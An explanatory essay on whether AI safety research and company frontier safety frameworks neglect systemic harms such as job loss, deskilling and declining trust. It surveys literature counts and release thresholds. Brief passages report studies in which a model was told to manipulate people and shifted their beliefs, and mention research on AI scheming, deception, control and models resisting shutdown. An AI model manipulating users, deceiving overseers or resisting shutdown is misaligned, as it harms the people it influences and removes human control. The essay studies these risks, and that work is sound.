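# Does AI safety's focus on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic risk leave systemic harms unaddressed?

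## What is the argument, and what counts as a systemic harm?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field work at universities, government institutes and the companies that build AI models. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, test what models can do, and look for ways to keep humans in control of systems that may come to outperform them. The risks they choose to work on make up the AI safety agenda, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

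Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that the field has three priorities: filtering harmful content, preventing the manipulation of human behaviour, and averting catastrophe from cyberattacks or biological weapons. They call all three pressing, but argue that an agenda built around them overlooks slower effects on how people earn a living, learn and share in wealth, and so overlooks the long-term course of society. The paper won an Outstanding Position Paper award in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. A position paper argues for a view and need not report an experiment, so the award is better evidence that the paper is well argued than that its claims are true.

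The claim is stronger in some passages than in others. In their introduction, the three authors write that "relatively less emphasis" has gone to the medium and long-term effects of generative AI. They later suggest that the disruption of human agency and economic dignity at work may be the greatest immediate risk. When they respond to people who would limit AI safety to catastrophe, they ask only for an additional focus on work. A reader can accept the mildest version and still doubt the strongest, because supporting it would require a comparison of harms that they do not attempt.

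### The three priorities in practice

Content filtering usually relies on a second, smaller model that checks what passes between a user and a chatbot. The filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) labels the user's request safe or unsafe, does the same for the reply, and lists the categories of harm involved. The developers of *Shieldstral* (2026) reduce every such decision to a yes-or-no question about a piece of content. They object that most filters give the same label whoever is asking, although text that suits a cybersecurity research tool could do damage on a mental health platform. OpenAI's Moderation API, another filter, gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers take the highest of these scores as the harmfulness of the text:

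$$h(y) = \max_c s_c(y)$$

Here $y$ is the text and $s_c(y)$ is its score in category $c$. The formula's only input is a single text. Each of a million competent translations should score close to zero, regardless of their combined effect on translators' livelihoods.

Manipulation is harder to measure because the tests need human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on topics in public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which pursued a hidden goal. The model was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics in one condition but not in the other. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.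 Everyone then rated their belief again and decided whether to back it with commitments, one of which involved money.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. They found that the model could manipulate when told to, and that it shifted both beliefs and behaviour. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. They also allow that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is the critics' central idea, and they give this as a reason for measuring small effects.

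One worry about biological weapons is that AI could teach beginners skills that used to take years of training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI gave a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility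 of no gain. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are best read as a record of mid-2025.

The filters assess individual texts, the DeepMind studies assess individual conversations, and the laboratory trial measures individual novices' progress. None of these designs measures harm that takes thousands of firms, schools or readers to produce.

### The six risks

Against these priorities Hazra and colleagues set six risks from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

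1. **Technical debt.** In the race to release models, companies cut corners on testing and leave society to pay later, through unstable jobs and incomes that people can no longer plan around.
2. **Automation faster than adaptation.** Firms move from assisting workers to replacing them before people can retrain, and the gap between high-skilled and lower-skilled workers widens.
3. **Declining shared prosperity.** A few AI firms and their investors collect most of the gains, while workers lose bargaining power and economic security.
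4. **Uneven access across the world.** Lower-income countries supply data and buy finished products, but they remain dependent on AI that richer countries build and govern.
5. **Impaired learning and knowledge.** Students and researchers who hand their thinking to AI learn less from the work, and teachers and reviewers struggle to tell when this has happened.
6. **Failing copyright.** Companies train models on the work of writers, artists and musicians without fair payment, then sell products that compete with them.

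The six items on this list are different kinds of harm. The copyright complaint concerns acts by identifiable companies, and authors and *The New York Times* have sued Anthropic and OpenAI over them. Technical debt includes untested releases, biased answers and false statements, which safety researchers would recognise as their own business. The distinctive harms on the list are those that no lawsuit or bug fix would address, such as a wage that falls across an occupation or a skill that a generation never acquires.

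### Accidents, misuse and structure

Systemic harm is harm that builds up across many uses of AI and that nobody can trace to one bad output, user or failure. It affects work, knowledge, institutions or the distribution of power.

The idea predates ChatGPT and appears in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means a person uses AI unethically, for instance to make a fake video for political disruption. An accident means a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", the person or system at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes the situation in which people make choices.

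Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. The two writers list labour displacement, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy among the possible structural effects of AI.

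Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a practical test, which asks what would have happened if one person had behaved better or one engineer had been more careful. If the harm would probably not have happened, misuse or accident describes it well enough. If the risk would have stayed much the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

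These categories overlap more than this suggests. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the system had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky driving would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

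Systemic harm is a narrower idea than structural risk because it covers only harm that accumulates, and it can serve as a category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of structural risk is a nuclear crisis that AI makes more likely by exposing hidden missiles. Such a crisis would be sudden and enormous, so it is a catastrophic risk with structural causes rather than a systemic harm.

The term also doesn't settle who is to blame. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, takes "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That seems too generous as a general rule. A company that sells software as a substitute for staff can foresee the result, even if no single sale produces it. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that lawyers use the term "oblique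 intent" for a known side effect of a deliberate act.

### Three cases

If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a letter that appears to come from a bank, that is misuse, because someone intended harm, used a particular text to cause it, and could have been stopped by a filter or an arrest. But if such letters become so common that people stop trusting genuine messages from their banks, the loss of trust is a systemic harm. No single letter caused that loss, and catching one fraudster would not reverse it.

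If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and a doctor acts on the result, that is an accident, and investigators can find the scan and the error. It is a different kind of problem if doctors across a country have relied on such systems for so long that they no longer notice mistakes. This is called deskilling, where people lose an ability because a machine now does the task for them, and it can spread even when the machine is almost always right.

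In a profession such as law, juniors might learn by drafting routine contracts. If an AI model could draft them well and cheaply, each firm would hire fewer juniors. The contracts would be sound, clients would pay less and no user would break a rule. Fifteen years later, though, the profession could be short of people experienced enough to handle the cases the model gets wrong. A single firm that kept training juniors would bear the cost alone and barely change the outcome. A more accurate model would, if anything, bring the shortage on sooner.

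This last case is invented, but some early evidence points in its direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations. It also cites studies from Denmark and the US that found no effect on overall employment. A fall in junior hiring does not by itself leave a profession without successors, and it could reverse.

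This definition makes systemic harms hard to prove, because a harm that nobody can trace to a particular output leaves no incident to report. The evidence has to come from comparisons across whole populations, where other causes, such as a change in interest rates, are hard to rule out.

### "Systemic risk" means something else

In finance, where the phrase "systemic risk" has been used longest, it means the breakdown of a whole system through the links between its parts. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that European legislators broadened the phrase to include AI's effects on society, and left much of the decision about what counts as a systemic risk to the companies that build the models.

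*Article 3* of the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes weapons development, offensive hacking and loss of control among its examples. The EU definition therefore covers much of what other writers call catastrophic risk. But it can miss widespread harm from weaker models, such as the harm that could result if thousands of employers screened applicants with the same outdated model.

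Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in yet another sense, which they note differs from the Act's. They mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They distinguish these from malicious use and malfunctions, a division similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Their definition is the closest to systemic harm, although their chapter also covers effects on individuals, such as loneliness among heavy users of AI companions.

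### Two research traditions

Whether researchers neglect systemic harms depends partly on which fields one counts. AI safety grew out of concern about controlling very capable systems, in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among others. The neighbouring field of AI ethics draws on the social sciences and critical theory to study harm from AI to people and groups, such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and only 609 on both. In their co-authorship network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Critics on the ethics side argue that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from harms that people already suffer.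 A common reply is that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Keywords classify papers only roughly, but the near-equal totals matter because many ethics researchers may be studying a subject that safety researchers leave alone.

### Four claims, and four meanings of "unaddressed"

The case that Hazra and colleagues make rests on four claims, and each could fail without the others.

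One claim is that the safety agenda is narrow. Its proponents cite safety research on misuse, deception and catastrophe, but they do not count how much work goes where. The *International AI Safety Report* contains evidence for both sides. Two of its eight sections on specific risks deal with labour markets and human autonomy, so the field's best-known survey does cover some systemic harms. But Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope for 2026 by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to leave broader concerns to a United Nations panel.

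Another claim is that systemic harms are real, which is a question for labour economists, psychologists and students of institutions. Most of the paper is about this. For the argument to hold, the harms must also be serious enough to compete for attention with a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Here Hazra and colleagues borrow the idea of accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms combine until society can no longer absorb them. Even if all of that is right, they still have to show that the safety field should take the problem on. Mass unemployment would be a grave harm, but dealing with it might still be a job for finance ministries. They reply that people's work bears directly on the broader mission of making AI beneficial, but several of their recommendations fall to governments and trade unions.

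The word "unaddressed" also has several possible meanings. One is that nobody studies the harm. That is false for the loss of junior jobs, since Bengio and colleagues cite studies of it, though most of that research comes from outside AI safety.

Calling a harm "unaddressed" can mean that nobody tests models for it. A test in this sense measures a particular model, ideally before release, so a survey of hiring three years later does not count. None of the filters, persuasion studies or laboratory trials described above would detect a decline in junior hiring.

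A developer can also study and test for a harm without making the results a release condition, meaning a test or risk finding that can delay, change or stop the release of a model. Tests for help with biological weapons have been release conditions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help. By contrast, a company might publish careful research on a model's effects on jobs and release the model the same day, whatever the research found.

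Finally, the harm may be nobody's responsibility. Bengio and colleagues observe that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and systemic harm is usually all three. Most countries have a ministry that deals with unemployment, but there may be no office that would notice if people slowly lost trust in written messages or lost the ability to check a machine's work.

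## What do AI safety researchers study?

Other researchers have done the counting that Hazra and colleagues left out. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) has the largest count, covering 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are on machine learning or language technology, and three are on ethics and society.

### What ten conferences published

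Silva and Oduro had language models sort the papers in two stages, using their titles and abstracts. First, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to keep doubtful cases as safety or ethics, because a later check could remove papers wrongly included but not recover those wrongly excluded. Another model then checked the 8,374 papers in those two classes and scored how central safety or ethics was to each. Silva and Oduro removed papers that treated the subject as a side note, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

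They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophic risks. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the one in AI companies' safety policies. For ethics, they used the usual definition, research on harm to people and groups.

To check the labels, they ran a sample through a model from a different developer. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper. They matched 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to count, but much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 on this question. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the original label in 96. These labels are reliable enough to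 show large differences between categories, but small differences deserve little weight.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. That put it ahead of ethics, which had 1,213 that year. Three topics made up 72% of all the safety papers. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, had 761. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find how it can go wrong, had 422. Alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as people intend, had 398.

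Nearly all of this research is about models. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as scores on a standard set of test questions. About 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems already in use and 0.4% audited a system. A larger share of ethics papers studied people, but still only 10.5%. Automated metrics can measure how well a model drafts contracts, but not what happens to the lawyers who used to draft them.

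Only 11% of safety abstracts contain even one sentence about harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. But catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content" were not coded as harm to people. A paper on stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon would therefore not count towards the 11%, unless its abstract also named some other harm. This makes the 11% a fair measure of how often safety researchers mention everyday social harm, but poor evidence about whether they care about people.

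### Catastrophe is rare as well

Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on catastrophic risk among the 2,182 in the proceedings, or 1.3%. Fourteen were on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (ways to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing damage) and one on biological risk. This suggests that catastrophic risk has not crowded everything else out of safety research. The result surprised Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the safety field.

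The figure of 28 understates the work that bears on catastrophe. Silva and Oduro count each paper once, under its main topic, so a red-teaming paper that tries to extract weapons instructions from a chatbot would appear under red-teaming. The figure also excludes 113 papers they list under scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI whose work they can't fully judge. That problem becomes more serious as systems grow more capable, and fear of losing control is one reason to study it. Many interpretability researchers also hope to catch a deceptive model by looking inside it. Still, the typical safety paper is about a general technique for understanding or restraining a model, and that technique may help against both hate speech and bioweapons.

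Conference papers also leave out much of companies' safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, including papers on the companies' own websites. Nine of the 80 (11%) were about tests for dangerous capabilities, compared with 0.5% of papers at Silva and Oduro's conferences. The company count is older and uses different categories, but a gap that wide suggests that companies publish much of this work outside the conferences. The largest groups were similar to those at the conferences, with 39% of the company papers about learning from human feedback and 24% about interpretability. None was about control, which was then a new idea.

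### Searching for the missing topics

Another approach is to pick a harm and look for papers about it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for papers on harm to thinking and mental health, particularly deskilling and addiction, by searching for keywords in titles and abstracts from the main machine learning and language conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 touched on safety and 10 on cognitive or mental health. In all the proceedings they searched, going back to 2022, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

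Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical reports and other documentation for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and checked by hand that each keyword had the intended meaning. Companies discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start, and paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years of the period, which ended in 2025. They paid very little attention to deskilling and addiction throughout. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted any discussion of a topic, so a mention does not mean that a company tested for the problem or tried to fix it.

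Ten papers in 18,000 is a tiny number, and no plausible correction would make it large, but the count is approximate. The two researchers had too many conference papers to check the matches by hand, and they present the results as trends. Their listed keywords for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could easily miss a paper about students who learn less when a chatbot helps them. An example from their own bibliography is Shen and Tamkin's 2026 preprint *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, whose title has none of those words.

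A bigger limit is that Chalkidis and Søgaard left socioeconomic and environmental risks out of the search, though they said they did not mean to play them down. Their count therefore does not cover jobs, wages or the concentration of wealth. Of the six risks that Hazra and colleagues list, it covers only one, impaired learning and knowledge.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

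Strauss and colleagues then searched the whole collection for subjects where AI in everyday use could do serious damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Papers on these subjects made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all generative AI research, much of which has nothing to do with safety, so they may overstate the neglect. The raw counts are more informative. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion. None dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

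Employment was not among their subjects either. They included "hiring" and "recruiting" only as keywords for commercial uses of AI. So neither search can show how many safety researchers study the future of work, the subject Hazra and colleagues care about most.

Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what companies know. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, and they suspect that Google DeepMind has been publishing less for competitive reasons. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and some may have studied the effects without publishing the results. Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its findings private or never did the research.

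### Does AI ethics fill the gap?

If safety researchers leave social harm to their colleagues in AI ethics, the gap might only be a division of labour. Silva and Oduro's breakdown of the ethics papers supports this for some harms. Fairness and discrimination account for 42% of the papers, and privacy and surveillance for another 23%. The breakdown also includes 190 papers on copyright, consent and the origin of data, and 187 on misinformation and public discourse. But only 58 papers deal mainly with labour and data work, and 33 with environmental and societal impact.

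Ethics researchers mostly study harms that someone can trace to a particular system, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. A fall in hiring across a whole occupation is harder to study with their methods, and it may leave no group with a claim of discrimination. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched FAccT, one of the main ethics conferences, and found that false information was the dominant topic. Economists and psychologists study jobs and skills, but they usually publish in their own journals, which these conference counts exclude.

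AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and added preprints from 35 safety labs and researchers to catch work that conferences miss. They used a language model to score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers included serious engagement with the other field's positions and connected them to their own field's, while 32 attacked the other field. Effects on labour were much more prominent in ethics papers, which also contained almost all the work on the management of workers by algorithm.

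Disengagement is less serious than it sounds. A paper on making image recognition cope with blurred photographs has little reason to discuss labour conditions, and most specialists in any science ignore neighbouring fields. The problem is more serious when safety work itself causes the harm. Silva and Oduro cite studies which found that both toxic-language filters and alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English. Because those studies were framed and published as ethics research, people who build filters and read only safety papers could miss them.

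The social divide between safety and ethics researchers is real but smaller than it appears from Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations are within one field. Of the 4,564 authors in their data with at least two papers, 51% had a record that mixed safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the fields. But that share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of co-authorship networks in general.

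Their better evidence measures how closely safety and ethics researchers are connected through co-authorship. Starting from a safety researcher and moving from co-author to co-author, one can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five steps. If the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned to researchers at random, the figure would be 21.5%. The two groups are somewhat further apart than chance would put them, but not completely separate.

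### How the definition changes the answer

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review of the safety literature, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), gave a very different picture from their 2026 study. They searched two large databases of academic research for AI papers using words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then narrowed some 2,800 results to 383 and sorted these by kind of risk. The largest of their eight groups concerned noise and outliers, for instance a classifier that fails because someone mislabelled its training data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than the fear of extinction and continues a tradition of safety engineering that includes aviation and medicine.

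The review is good evidence that much practical safety work exists. It probably understates the work on catastrophe, because it left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites central to parts of the field. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the field's recent growth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose lessons applied to only one area of use, which could rule out a study of AI in schools.

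The review doesn't answer Hazra and colleagues, though, because none of its eight groups is about work, knowledge or institutions. A field can be broad, covering noisy data, hostile attacks and robots that explore unsafely, without addressing harms such as a translator losing most of her clients.

Silva and Oduro measured how much the choice of definition matters by comparing their labels for 4,317 papers with those Roytburg and Miller had given the same papers. The two teams largely agreed on ethics, with Silva and Oduro giving that label to 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics. They agreed much less on safety. Silva and Oduro classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers as safety, 31% as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller follow an older, wider usage in which making any model robust counts as safety.

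Wider definitions still are possible. *AI safety: State of the Field through Quantitative Lens* (2020) treats AI ethics and AI policy as branches of AI safety, alongside the technical work. Applying that idea to Silva and Oduro's figures changes the picture completely:

| What counts as AI safety | Papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| The narrow definition | 2,182 | 11% |
| The narrow definition plus papers on social bias | 2,872 | about 27% |
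| All safety and ethics papers | 6,408 | 55% |

The middle row assumes that papers on social bias mention harm as often as other ethics papers do. Someone could use the top row to argue that safety researchers ignore people, or the bottom row to argue the opposite, even though the underlying papers are the same. Including robustness research would add papers on unreliable predictions to the field, but few, if any, on society.

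The same problem affects searches for research on systemic harm. Silva and Oduro's list of safety topics has no entry for work or institutions, so under their rules a paper about mass unemployment would normally count as ethics. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge a branch called systemic AI safety, which tries to reduce risk by changing the settings in which AI operates, but they exclude it from their count. Neither result can show that safety researchers never write about systemic harms, because the categories excluded that research in advance.

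The result for labour holds up better, because papers mainly about labour and data work make up less than 1% of the 6,408 even if every ethics paper counts as safety. Deskilling is also nearly absent from Chalkidis and Søgaard's search. Together, these findings support a modest version of the claim, that researchers at the main AI conferences, whatever they call their field, mostly study models and rarely study how widespread use affects jobs or skills. The stronger claim, that these harms go unstudied because safety researchers focus on catastrophe, does not fit the literature, because few papers study catastrophe either.

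The number of papers on a topic is also a weak guide to its influence. The 11 conference papers on tests for dangerous capabilities may matter more than the 761 on interpretability if companies use such tests to decide whether to release a model.

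## What do company policies and public rules require?

Companies use such tests to decide whether to release a model. They explain how in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn parts of them into law.

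### How a capability threshold works

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes the procedure in detail.

Google starts from a harm and works backwards. Its staff take a kind of severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and trace the main ways a model could contribute to it. The smallest set of abilities that the model would need becomes the threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. The process then runs as follows:

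1. Before a new frontier model first goes to outside users, Google tests how close it is to each level. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power, so that they don't underestimate what users could get out of it.
2. Each level has an alert threshold, which warns that the model may reach the level before the next full assessment. A model that sets off the alert gets a closer analysis and a response plan. If the model still seems far from the level, the plan may simply be to adjust the alert.
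3. When a model reaches the level, engineers build safeguards against misuse. They might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts or verify who the users are. They also attack these safeguards to see whether they hold.
4. Staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. An internal governance body reviews the argument, and the model goes to outside users only if that body accepts the remaining risk.
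6. After release, Google monitors for incidents and may revise the safety case.

The governance body has plenty of room for judgement and can consider, among other things, what rival models already do. Google reasons that if another company offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each risk. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. By 1 September it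 had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for the release.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI announced only a partial pause. It may have met the condition by specifying the new controls at the same time. Either way, OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had to follow itself, and Constantin reported that it was already rewriting the framework.

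Such revisions are common. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own since September 2023.

### Which risks have thresholds

The three companies' frameworks overlap most on biological and chemical weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 version, Google's April 2026 version and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

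| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | No threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No separate threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that undermines human control | Under study | Threshold | Lower-level threshold |
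| Manipulation | Left to other policies | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| Discrimination | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Loss of jobs or skills | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chooses which risks get a threshold. Each must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, meaning it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", so that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

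The shortage of experienced lawyers imagined earlier would meet only some of these criteria. If similar shortages occurred in many professions, the damage could easily reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But developers can't learn from testing a model how many juniors firms will stop hiring, and the harm would take years to arrive. A government could also remedy it, at least in principle, by paying firms to train people. A slow harm can meet the last criterion only if it is irreversible, which is difficult to show in advance.

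Anthropic comes closer to addressing systemic harm in one respect. It wants safeguards on AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, partly because such automation could rapidly upset the global balance of power. Systemic harm also affects the distribution of power, but Anthropic is concerned about a sudden shift, and for now it tests only whether models can automate AI research.

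Even for catastrophic risks, Anthropic no longer automatically delays when a model reaches a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy firmly commits it to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its close competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. In other situations, it promises only to seriously consider a pause.

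Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to jobs, because if one company withheld a model to protect translators, the translators' clients could switch to another company's model the same day.

### Manipulation has a weaker place than the critics suggest

Hazra and colleagues list preventing manipulation as one of AI safety's three priorities. Researchers study manipulation, but of these three companies, only Google has a threshold for it.

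Google's threshold for manipulation applies to a model that could "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so add to harm on a severe scale. Google added the category in September 2025 and developed tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind are tests of this kind. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It also argues against very costly security for manipulative models, because the harm would unfold more slowly than other harms and society could defend itself.

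OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change as a sign that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. That is accurate about the framework, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion instead to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

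OpenAI gave two reasons for handling persuasion outside its main safety policy. Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Critics of the safety agenda make much the same observation about the social character of harms, but they see it as a reason to widen AI safety.

Regulation then led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal duties in Europe and California, covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The framework sets three tiers of ability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand, partly because influence operations depend on how people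 use a model. That is a reasonable point about measurement, but it means no test result for manipulation could hold back a release.

Anthropic has no threshold for models that persuade the public, but it suggests that developers gather evidence on whether their models tend to deceive or manipulate users, to help make the case that the models won't sabotage human control.

### Discrimination and the EU Code of Practice

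Company frameworks usually focus on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but Silva and Oduro identify NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions that include social harms. NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. That review could in principle delay a product, so it is the closest any of these company policies comes to a release condition for social harm. Cohere covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Neither company's framework covers lost jobs or skills.

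The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act uses to mean large-scale risks from those models. The European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice to explain how. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this assessment optional, and civil society groups protested.

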